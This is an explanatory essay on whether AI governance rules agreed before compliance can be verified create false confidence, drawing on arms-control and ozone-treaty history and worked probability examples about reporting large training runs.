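# Governance rules without verification, and whether they create false confidence

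## What verification means and what the dispute over order is about

Governments and companies have begun to agree on rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone can reliably check whether the parties follow them. This checking is called verification. Much of the AI debate's vocabulary comes from arms control, where states have argued for decades over satellites, seismometers and inspectors. The dispute over order is about whether the parties should agree on an AI rule that nobody can yet check, or wait until somebody can.

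Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from loosely defined terms. It helps to define them first and apply them to a single rule.

### One rule, followed through

A rule might require developers to report any training run above a set size before it starts. Training is the stage at which an AI model learns from data, and the usual measure of a run's size is training compute, the number of calculations performed in the run. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so other governments might well want warning of a very large run.

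A promise companies make at a summit to report such runs is a pledge, a public commitment without legal force, while a treaty or law that obliges them to report is a binding rule. California's SB 53, a transparency law for the most advanced ("frontier") AI, is a binding rule. California is still deciding how to implement it, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

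The developer files a self-report, which is its own account of its conduct. A regulator learns nothing from it about runs the developer did not disclose. To learn about those runs, the regulator needs monitoring, which means collecting information about what developers do, for instance from chip sales, electricity use or data-centre logs. Verification is the next step, in which someone uses that information to judge whether the developer kept the rule. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, defines verification in nearly those terms, as does a panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007). Writers on AI often use the word more loosely. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses it for any process by which states can assess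 each other's compliance, including reporting.

Monitoring can fall further short of verification than it seems, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, and a data centre holds 50,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At full speed, the centre does 5 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second and crosses the threshold in about 23 days. At 40 per cent of capacity, it needs about 58 days. So an inspector who has counted the chips and knows that they ran for 40 days cannot tell whether the developer crossed the threshold. The inspector may not even know that the chips were training a model. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes.

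The inspector lacks a measurement tool, meaning any instrument or method that verification relies on. Here it might be a tamper-evident record of what each chip did. Other rules call for other tools, such as a test of a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. Some rules, such as one requiring a company to "develop AI responsibly", are too vague for any tool to measure. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims as a separate task.

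Enforcement is what happens once somebody finds a breach. Daley describes a version of the reporting rule in which the United States and China agree to declare every run above a threshold. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access where the two did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and how to respond, perhaps with closer inspection or a suspension of reciprocal market access. Many real commitments stop well short of this. For example, the accord that six technology firms signed at the White House in September 2026 names no consequences for a firm that ignores it, as The News International noted in *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

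### A rule can bind without checks, and a pledge can have them

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, treats an agreement's legal force and its arrangements for monitoring as separate features. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, is a binding treaty but has no standing system for verifying compliance. People often overlook this distinction and assume that a binding rule is checked and a voluntary one is mere words.

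The opposite case is less familiar and, for AI, more interesting. In 1986 the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), from both sides of the Cold War, adopted the *Document of the Stockholm Conference*. It required a state planning a military exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks to notify all the others 42 days ahead. For the larger exercises, the state also had to invite up to two observers from each of the others. But a state that called an exercise without warning its own troops had to notify the others only when the exercise began, and hosts could keep observers away from restricted sites.

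The document was "politically binding", so in law it was a pledge. Yet under it the Soviet Union accepted, for the first time, automatic on-site inspection of conventional forces deep in its own territory, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Europe Security Pact Approved*. Schärli reviewed 18 of the inspections that followed and found that the inspectors' reports suggested a general will to apply the provisions properly, though there were occasional rumours that some inspections had gone against the spirit of the agreement.

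The parallel with AI has limits, since an armoured division on manoeuvres is much harder to hide than a computation. But Stockholm shows that commitments can be checked without a treaty. A company that has made only a voluntary promise to report its large training runs could still let an auditor inspect its logs.

### What checks are for

In the arms control literature, verification has three purposes: to deter breaches, to detect them in time for others to respond, and to let those who comply prove it. A set of checks may serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

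Deterrence requires the least from the technology. UNIDIR and VERTIC argue that even low levels of verification can deter, because a would-be cheat can never be sure of escaping notice. The level needed depends on the stakes. Suppose a cheat gains *G* if undetected, but if detected forfeits the gain and incurs a penalty *L*. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the penalty is four times the gain, that threshold is one in five. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the threshold is nine in ten, and if there is no penalty, only certain detection is enough. This is presumably why the United Nations panel insisted on "clear and assured consequences" as a condition of deterrence.

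The formula also shows why it is risky to apply lessons from older treaties directly to AI. Daley allows that a large enough lead in frontier AI might give its holder a lasting and decisive advantage. If a government believes that, *G* is enormous, and the kind of checks that kept countries honest about troop exercises would do little. If the rule concerns something less consequential, such as reporting a security incident, fairly crude checks may be enough.

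UNIDIR and VERTIC propose that verification should offer a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for action. For a missile force, that may leave months, because a few extra missiles seldom change the balance. A trained AI model, however, is a file that can easily be copied. A verification system provides "information, not a warning", in Daley's words, if it finds a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

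Checks let honest parties reassure others by showing a clean record, but a violator can show one too if the checks are weak enough. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a violator may use the verification system to claim a "clean bill of health", though they consider such cases relatively rare.

False confidence means believing more firmly than the evidence warrants that others are keeping a rule, and lowering one's guard as a result. How much a clean inspection should reassure a government depends on how likely the inspectors were to catch a violation. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is hiding large training runs, and inspectors who never raise false alarms find nothing. If the inspectors would catch such runs 30 per cent of the time, the government should lower its estimate only to about 15 per cent. If they would catch them 95 per cent of the time, the estimate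 should fall to about 1 per cent. A government that treats the first result as if it were the second has false confidence.

### No verification, rudimentary verification, strong verification

Under the reporting rule, no verification means that developers file reports and nobody checks them. Rudimentary verification means that checks exist but would miss many serious breaches. For example, a regulator might compare the reports with chip sales and satellite images of data centres. This could catch a careless cheat, but not one who split a run among several sites. Strong verification would pass the handbook's test by having a good chance of finding a significant breach in time to act. It would probably need both trustworthy records from the hardware and inspectors with access to the hardware.

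These are ranges on a scale. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checking mechanisms, how deep inspectors may go, and whether inspections start automatically or a party can refuse them. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 58.69. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles scored 53.74, the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights 36.47, the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82 and the Seabed Treaty 13.82. The scores are less reliable than their decimals suggest, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and scored what an agreement provides for rather than what its inspectors would catch. It is still useful to know that the scores vary widely and that even the highest is far below 100.

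Deciding what counts as "strong" on such a scale is partly a political matter, because engineers can estimate how large a hidden run a system would miss, and how often, but not how much of that risk a government should accept. Daley expects opponents of any agreement to present every conceivable evasion as proof that it cannot be verified.

Much of the dispute over order comes from confusing the first two levels. People who say that arms control began without verification may mean treaties that had limited checks from the start, with each side using its own satellites and sensors, which arms controllers call national technical means. Others, who say that unverified treaties shelter cheats, may be thinking of agreements with almost no checks. Both can be right because they are talking about different kinds of agreement.

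Rudimentary verification deters violations better than no verification, but it may be worse for reassurance, because people can cite a clean report even when a weak check has missed violations. Its effects therefore don't simply fall halfway between those of no verification and full verification.

### Three positions and four questions

One view is that rules without verification create false confidence, because people trust promises that nobody can test and become less careful. The rules-first view is that parties should agree on rules before good measurement tools exist, since arms control began with crude checks that later improved. The tools-first view is that parties should build and test the tools before or while they develop the rules that depend on them.

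The last position has gained support in 2026. In July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* interprets this request as a call for verification technology. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control will fail without the means to check commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, expects verification to turn voluntary principles into credible action, which fits better with having the principles first.

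Arms control experts never settled the matter either. A 2007 United Nations panel that included experts from the United States, Russia and China preferred agreements whose verification could catch a breach before it threatened their core purpose. Its next recommendation was that states that could not confidently achieve this might consider going ahead by other means.

The camps disagree on four factual questions, and the answers may not all favour the same camp. For example, someone could accept that unverified rules mislead people and still want rules first, if they expect weak checks to improve fast enough.

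- Do unverified rules really mislead anyone? A government that distrusts a pledge and keeps its intelligence services at work loses little by signing. Voters and legislators who hear that companies have "agreed safety rules" may be easier to lull.
- Do weak checks get better? Sometimes they do: UNIDIR and VERTIC report that the checks in the 1987 missile treaty gave the negotiators of START I a model. The wait can also be very long. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in 1925, and the UN General Assembly in effect gave it a verification mechanism only from 1980.
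- Do checks change behaviour? Harack and colleagues think an agreement unlikely to have much effect on states if nobody can detect defection. But states that mean to comply may also be the readiest to accept inspectors, in which case good checks and good conduct would go together without one causing the other. Wan and colleagues attribute the strongest systems to political symmetry between the parties, which makes this hard to rule out.
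- Can anyone check AI at all? The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, considers it a mistake to apply the counting and capping of arms control to a general-purpose technology. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not today verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that existing hardware, which lets outsiders test private data without seeing it, is probably enough to make a start, though perhaps not against a great power determined to break it. Tests of the models themselves face a separate difficulty, which Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*: AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

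## The case that rules without verification mislead

A company or government that means to keep a rule will sign it. If nobody can check compliance, one that means to break the rule will sign too, because refusing would attract suspicion and signing carries almost no risk of exposure. Others nonetheless take the signature as evidence of good intentions and guard less carefully against a breach. For example, an intelligence agency may move its analysts to other work, or a legislature may shelve a bill. The violator gains time and can answer any accusation by pointing to its signature.

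On this view, an unverified rule can be worse than no rule, because without it the violator's rivals would have stayed watchful. The argument fails if violators usually refuse to sign, because a signature is then good evidence of compliance. It also fails if observers know that violators sign too, since they then learn nothing from a signature and are no worse off for it. And it fails if observers believe the promise but keep up their precautions, because their mistake then does no harm.

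### How much a signature should reassure

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer would secretly break a rule on training runs. Suppose 95 per cent of developers who would keep the rule sign it, as do 90 per cent of those who would break it. Among 1,000 developers, 760 of the 800 compliers and 180 of the 200 violators would sign. Violators would then make up 180 of the 940 signatories, or about 19 per cent, so knowing that a developer has signed barely changes the estimated chance that it would break the rule.

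Another observer might think that only 30 per cent of violators would dare to sign. This observer would expect 60 violators among 820 signatories, and so put the chance that a signatory is a violator at about 7 per cent. The developers are the same in both cases, so the error comes entirely from underestimating how readily violators sign. A signature multiplies the odds that a developer is a violator by the share of violators who sign, divided by the share of compliers who sign. The true ratio is 0.90/0.95, which is close to 1, but the mistaken observer uses 0.30/0.95, which is less than a third.

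The error matters if it changes what the observer does next. Suppose a precaution, such as running independent tests on the developer's models, costs one-eighth of the damage it would prevent if the developer cheated. It is worth paying for if the chance of cheating is above 12.5 per cent. An observer who puts that chance at 7 per cent when it is 19 per cent will therefore drop a precaution they should keep.

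Weak inspection can produce the same mistake. Suppose inspectors visit every signatory, never raise a false alarm and catch half of the violators. The other 90 violators get clean reports, as do the 760 compliers, so a clean report lowers the chance of a violation from 19 per cent to about 11 per cent. The observer can now reasonably drop the precaution. But if the inspectors catch only 5 per cent of violators, 171 violators get clean reports, and a clean report lowers the chance only to about 18 per cent. An observer who believes the inspectors catch half will then drop a precaution that is still worth taking. One who also misjudges what a signature shows will put the chance at about 4 per cent.

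The inspectors with a 5 per cent detection rate do no harm to anyone who knows that rate. Such a person correctly lowers the estimate from 19.1 to 18.4 per cent and keeps the precaution. A crude system with a published detection rate may therefore be safer than a better one whose detection rate nobody has measured.

All these figures assume that the rule changes nobody's conduct, which people who want rules first would dispute. If signing, or the small risk of getting caught, persuaded about 70 of the 200 would-be violators to comply, the chance that a signatory was violating the rule would fall to 12.5 per cent, and the precaution would no longer be worth taking. The mistaken observer's figure of 7 per cent would be correct if about 120 were persuaded.

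### Bolton's attack on a set of weak checks

The classic statement of the argument is John Bolton's *US Statement to the Fifth BWC Review Conference* (2001), a speech he gave in Geneva on 19 November as US Under Secretary of State for arms control. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added checks to the treaty, and Bolton explained why the United States had rejected the draft. *Skepticism Triumphant* (Miller, 2003) recounts that he told reporters that day the draft was "dead".

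Bolton argued that a state with a secret weapons programme would leave it out of its self-reports. The protocol would then have given that state the convention's "stamp of approval" and a "safe harbor", while "lulling us into a false sense of security". He said that other governments had privately called the draft flawed, or "better than nothing", and he denied that it was even that. He called relying on it a "Maginot treaty" approach, after the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

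Bolton named six states to show that violators also sign the Biological Weapons Convention. He said that five were pursuing biological weapons and that Sudan was interested in them. Four of the six (Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya) were full members of the convention. If he was right about those four, membership did little to exclude violators. But he also called the existence of Iraq's programme "beyond dispute", and the American teams that searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpile of biological weapons. Without good verification, a government can also be too sure that another state is cheating.

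Bolton opposed a plan to add checks to a treaty that had none, so his argument counts against modest first steps as well as bare promises. This is a problem for anyone who worries about false confidence in AI pledges and proposes a small inspection scheme as the cure. If a clean report from poor inspectors helps cheats avoid suspicion, the scheme could make things worse until it improves.

But Bolton's case depends on somebody overrating the checks, and his own speech suggests that governments had not. The United States had used its own intelligence to judge who was cheating, and by his account the other governments had seen the draft's weaknesses for themselves. It is easier to imagine the protocol giving false confidence to the public, or to a legislature deciding how much to spend on biodefence, but Bolton offered no evidence about either.

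He also said that United Nations inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s had "unprecedented intrusiveness" and still could not fully dismantle the country's biological weapons programme. This is a good reason to doubt that the milder protocol would have caught a determined cheat, but it is equally a reason to doubt much stronger systems. Taken far enough, it becomes an argument against inspections of any kind.

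Bolton instead proposed mostly national action. Each state would make biological weapons work a crime, control access to dangerous microbes and adopt a code of conduct for scientists. The main international check would require states to accept inspectors if the UN Secretary-General called for an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or an alleged attack. Otherwise, the package relied on states to enforce their own laws, and a government with a secret programme could pass such a law as easily as it could sign a protocol. Bolton defended the plan by telling reporters that national laws would achieve more than another seven years of negotiation.

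### Detection without a response

Bolton objected that the protocol would not catch cheats. Forty years earlier, the American strategist Fred Iklé had argued in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961) that catching them would not be enough. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, observes that opponents of arms control like to quote the title as a rhetorical question. Iklé meant it as a real one, and he later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

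Iklé reasoned that a would-be violator cares about whether it will still gain after everyone has reacted. It may expect to discourage the reaction, get around it or absorb it. His earlier memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), listed the possible reactions: world opinion, a political response from the injured country, military steps to restore the position that would have existed without the agreement, and steps that went further. He had little faith in world opinion, because "memory is so short".

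Merely restoring the old position after a violation hardly deters cheating, as Iklé saw, because a violator gains if it escapes notice and is only back where it started if it gets caught. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter violations, the other country must show beforehand that it would do more than catch up. It must be willing to pay for a larger defence effort and accept the risk of a sharper arms race, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice".

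If a government obeys a ban on training certain AI models and then discovers that a rival has broken it, the government might not be able to regain its old position. It can resume its own training, but it cannot recover the months it spent holding back.

The standard historical example is Germany between the wars. When the Nazi regime sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, no treaty party, including Britain and France, took enforcement action, as the Hudson Institute's *Sanctions on Iran Won't Be Cranked Back Up* notes. Better monitoring would have made no difference, since everyone could see the troops.

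In a 1983 article, Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican critic of arms control with the Soviet Union, tried to explain why democracies react so weakly to violations of arms agreements. Building on Iklé, he argued that politicians who have staked their reputations on an agreement do not want to announce that it has failed, and that announcing a breach also obliges them to propose something expensive and frightening in its place. He added that it is never a good time to accuse the other side while talks continue, and that each ally can cite the others' reluctance to justify its own. He repeated Iklé's example of Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him from saying that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles. President Reagan's national security adviser sent the president Wallop's article, which is now in the Reagan Library's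 folder *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy*.

If Wallop is right, an agreement can weaken a government's response even to breaches it has detected. Roberts is less pessimistic. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling suspected breaches, and an American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to get North Korea to agree to terms in the 1990s. But Roberts also found that states seldom punish cheating that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq's.

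A government that alleges a breach also needs evidence that others find credible. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many friendly governments, and according to Roberts the episode left them doubting American evidence in general. Iklé had said that proof of a breach must strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". This is a reason to want international inspectors even when a government's own intelligence is good enough to convince that government.

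Wallop described how an agreement can also mislead when nobody breaks it. The 1972 SALT I agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited the number of missile launchers, largely because American satellites could photograph and count silos. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its older missiles with more powerful ones, often carrying several warheads each. In Wallop's telling, this stretched the agreement's definitions without directly violating it, and produced the threat the American negotiators had wanted to prevent. He concluded that the American government had been deceived chiefly "by its own fancies". Wallop was arguing against further treaties, so his account is hardly neutral, but the mechanism is plausible. Daley sees the same risk for AI, where more efficient algorithms could let a developer stay under a limit on training compute and still build the kind of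 model the limit was meant to prevent. Inspectors could then accurately report that the developer had kept the rule, and the public would draw the wrong conclusion.

### Add checks, wait for them, or refuse to sign

People who accept that unverified rules mislead still disagree about what to do, and many want to add verification. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational for either country only if it has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Wagman therefore favours a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous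 research, with verification at its centre because the parties do not trust each other. Daley answers Iklé by calling for monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenging a suspect run, so that governments can respond before the developer has finished.

Adding verification answers the argument only if the checks are good or everyone knows how bad they are. Otherwise, Bolton's objection applies to the checks too.

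A government could instead decline to sign until good checks exist. This avoids misleading anyone, but it restrains nobody in the meantime, and it is hard to know when to stop waiting. Daley's account of the nuclear test ban talks illustrates this. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements rather than findings of seismology. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, because banning them would have required intrusive inspections. Opponents of a complete ban had warned that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but the opponents could stress the assumptions most favourable to the cheat. A government that says it is waiting for adequate verification ought to say beforehand what would count as adequate.

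Dodge and Hochberg (2026) draw the most drastic conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, which opposes any AI agreement between the United States and China. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat. They argue that American companies would mostly obey, because American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese developers did not. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so in their view it gains from anything that slows the United States down. They consider inspection hopeless because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with "no inspectable change in inventory".

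Part of this problem does not depend on false confidence. If American law holds American companies to the treaty while Chinese companies ignore it, the United States loses ground even if nobody in Washington believes Beijing, so telling people how weak the checks are would not help. A right to withdraw would limit the loss, but only if the government used it. Wallop thought governments rarely would, because threats to leave a treaty over some future breach tend not to be carried out.

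Their case is weaker on the facts about China and on inspection. Their claim that Beijing intends to cheat on an AI agreement is a prediction, based on its record on trade agreements and on analogies to interwar Germany and the Soviet Union. Those examples show that cheating happens, but not how often a country in China's position would cheat if it thought the other side might find out. On inspection, a rule on very large training runs concerns chips and electricity, which are easier to observe than how people use a finished model, as in the examples of the legal brief and the fraudulent email.

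Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on verification. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, manufacturing equipment, cloud access and expertise, and they cite estimates that these advantages have a half-life of five to ten years. But they also describe gaps in the present controls. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of public tenders found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg take this as proof that nobody could enforce an AI treaty. Export controls are rules too, however, and a government that cannot tell where the chips are may feel safer than it should.

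### Would anybody be fooled?

The main reply to this argument is that the people who matter would see that weak checks are weak. Baker (2023) assumes this in a footnote to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reasoning that high-stakes verification systems attract close scrutiny from experts, so a weak one "will likely be perceived as such". Baker still thinks weak checks are dangerous, but because they leave states with too little confidence in each other, which is nearly the opposite of Bolton's reason. States that know the checks are poor have less to fear from breaking the rule, and more reason to break it first in case the others do.

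The assumption matters for policy. Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system for AI, with legal powers and methods that let governments close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. That advice is sensible if everyone understands that the system is incomplete, but if they don't, it is the mistake Bolton warned against.

Baker's history of nuclear inspections gives some support to each side. Each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one. But the early international inspections repeatedly missed facilities that states had not reported, and governments greatly strengthened the inspections only after Iraq had come close to a bomb despite them. Either experts had not seen the weakness or they had seen it and could not get anyone to act, and a voter or legislator would have been no safer in the second case than in the first.

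Experts can scrutinize AI pledges quickly. Within days of the September 2026 accord at the White House, The News International reported that President Trump had called it "morally binding" and that safety advocates had replied that this was not the same as enforceable. It is less clear how many voters noticed the difference between the two.

A rule has misled someone only if they dropped a precaution because of misplaced trust in it, so a breach alone is not enough evidence. Cold War critics of arms control made this charge for decades, usually calling it "lulling", but it has a poor record. *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), by Stimson Center co-founder Michael Krepon, collects examples. When the Senate considered the 1963 test ban, Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the chiefs' most serious reservation was that "euphoria" would reduce Western vigilance.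 Krepon calls such warnings false alarms. A *Foreign Affairs* review of Carnesale and Haass's *Superpower Arms Control* (1987) reported that the book's evidence did not show agreements lulling the United States into spending less on defence, "quite the contrary".

The Joint Chiefs asked for safeguards against complacency after the 1963 test ban treaty, and the Senate insisted on them. The United States went on to conduct more than 700 underground tests. It may have stayed alert partly because of these warnings. If so, complacency is a real danger with a known remedy, which is to agree on the precautions at the same time as the rule.

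Trachtenberg (2021) argues in *Overselling and Underperforming* that the United States cut its nuclear arsenal under successive treaties and often failed to modernise what was left, while Moscow kept developing better weapons and circumvented or broke the rules. The contrast is fair, but it does not show why Washington held back. The treaties required some of the cuts, and a government can postpone new missiles to save money or because it no longer expects a war. Records of officials cancelling a programme because they trusted Soviet compliance would be much better evidence of false confidence than the size of the arsenal.

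The best evidence that promises make people relax comes from domestic politics. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This is a little worrying for AI, where announcements tend to stress how many leading developers have signed.

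The effect may not always run in that direction. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) sets out the competing hypothesis that voluntary action by companies draws attention to a problem and so increases support for a law. Even where support falls, people may not have been misled, because it is reasonable to want less regulation if a voluntary programme really reduces pollution.

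A similar experiment on AI could separate the two. Researchers could show one group of voters or legislators an AI safety accord, show a second group the same accord with a plain statement that nobody checks it, and show a third group neither. They would then ask everyone how likely the companies are to comply and whether they support a binding law. If support for the law fell only in the first group, the accord would have misled people. If support fell equally in the first two groups, people would have been content with an unchecked promise, and Bolton's argument would not apply to them.

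## The case for agreeing rules first

People who want rules first mostly accept that signing an agreement proves little about compliance. They argue that nobody pays for a sensor network or an inspectorate to police a rule that does not exist, so a government that holds out for good tools may be waiting for something only the rule would produce. In the meantime, they think the parties should use whatever crude checks they have, so their argument does not support starting with no checks at all.

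Several separate arguments support the view, and they are not equally good.

### Deciding what to measure

Someone has to define an incident before anyone can count incidents. California's SB 53 makes developers report "critical safety incidents", which include the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and events involving loss of control. New York's RAISE Act sets a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. A legal deadline lets a regulator ask when a company's staff first knew of an incident and when they reported it, and gives the company a reason to keep logs that show both. But a deadline doesn't reveal an incident that everyone keeps quiet about.

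The treaties on the ozone layer are a more complete example. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework agreement that committed them to cooperate on research and observation but did not limit any chemicals. British scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole two months later. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. CFCs were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. Governments reported their own figures every year, and no inspectors checked them.

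In 2018 independent scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported in *Nature* that emissions of the ozone-depleting chemical CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the chemical. By 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

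Because the protocol banned CFC-11, a rise in emissions was evidence of a breach and not just of higher production. But scientists had been sampling the air for CFC-11 since the 1970s, before the protocol existed. CFC-11 also lasts for about half a century and spreads around the world, so a secret factory leaves evidence in the air everywhere, while a secret training run leaves nothing comparable. Even with that advantage, scientists needed about five years to notice the breach, and they had too few stations to locate the rest of it.

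### Money, staff and a standard to cite

A rule can also create an institution with a budget and an interest in better tools. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force, but the organisation preparing for it runs a network of about 300 sensor stations. As Baker recounts, the network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The ozone treaties gained regular scientific assessments and, from 1990, a fund to help poorer countries comply.

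Signing an agreement doesn't guarantee any of this. The Biological Weapons Convention has gone half a century without a verification body. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* warns that mechanisms which exist on paper can go unused, and cites the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States. After the United States shot the balloon down, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. So the argument works much better for agreements that provide money and staff than for a communiqué.

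A written rule also helps people outside government. The Soviet Union made non-binding promises about human rights in the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, adopted by the CSCE, the conference that later produced the Stockholm document. In 1976 Soviet dissidents formed a group in Moscow to document breaches, and Western governments raised its cases at later meetings. Both could quote a text that Soviet leaders had signed. But the Soviet authorities arrested the group's founder, Yuri Orlov, in 1977.

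An engineer at an AI company who sees colleagues skip a promised test is in a safer position than Orlov but, like him, needs protection from retaliation and a promise specific enough that its breach can be shown. A court also needs a specific standard, as does a competitor that has paid for safety measures its rivals have quietly dropped.

### The cost of waiting

While governments wait, companies build products, customers come to depend on them, and more people have a stake in keeping things as they are. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* makes this argument about the United States and China, warning that the chance to agree on AI safety rules is closing as commercial networks expand.

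Missile exports show how a problem can grow before governments agree on rules. By the time seven Western governments agreed on export limits in 1987, the Soviet Union had already sold Scud missiles to several countries, and North Korea had learned to copy them. North Korea never joined the agreement and became a major seller. If governments had agreed on limits ten years earlier, they might have had a much smaller problem to deal with, although the Soviet Union would have had to join.

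But waiting can also help. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced its support for international limits in 1986, when substitutes looked feasible. It would have opposed such limits in 1977. An early rule can also itself become entrenched. Laws and inspectorates built around training compute would give many people an interest in keeping that measure even after more efficient algorithms had made it outdated.

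The last argument is that demanding perfect verification can block any agreement, since no system catches everything. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's authority on money laundering, proposes checks that make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice. The ozone case supports her. A secret source of CFC-11 wasn't traced to a region of China until 2019, so governments that insisted on that ability before signing would have waited 32 years. They could safely go ahead without it because a few undetected tonnes would not have ruined the ozone layer. It is much less clear how much cheating an AI agreement could tolerate, and advocates of rules first sometimes don't address this when they complain about perfectionism.

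### Promises that worked without checks

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which were meant for the battlefield rather than long-range strikes. It would also remove nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, largely matched him eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin repeated the Soviet promises for Russia in January 1992. These statements, known as the presidential nuclear initiatives, had no legal force and no provisions for verification.

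Bush also ordered bombers to stand down, and by the end of the next day, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert (Koch 2012, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*). According to Koch, the whole American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest cut in so short a time in the country's history. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, credit the promises with reducing tactical weapons by at least 25,000, a deeper cut than any treaty had achieved.

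Both governments had strong reasons of their own to do this. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and Moscow and Washington both feared losing track of small nuclear weapons in its outer republics. Sokov and Potter report that an armed group in Azerbaijan tried to seize some of these weapons. Both sides also wanted to spend less. The Soviet reply came so fast that Bush's speech surely affected its timing and probably its scale, but the promises sped up something both leaders wanted anyway.

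Neither side risked much if the other cheated, because both could reverse their steps. Bombers can go back on alert, and the United States kept some of its naval warheads in storage until after 2010. A Russian general said in 2007 that Russia could put tactical weapons back on its ships "if necessary". Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, advise governments that want others to reciprocate to choose steps that require sacrifice and are difficult to reverse, because such steps show real intent. A reversible step is safer to take without verification, but it gives a suspicious rival less evidence of that intent.

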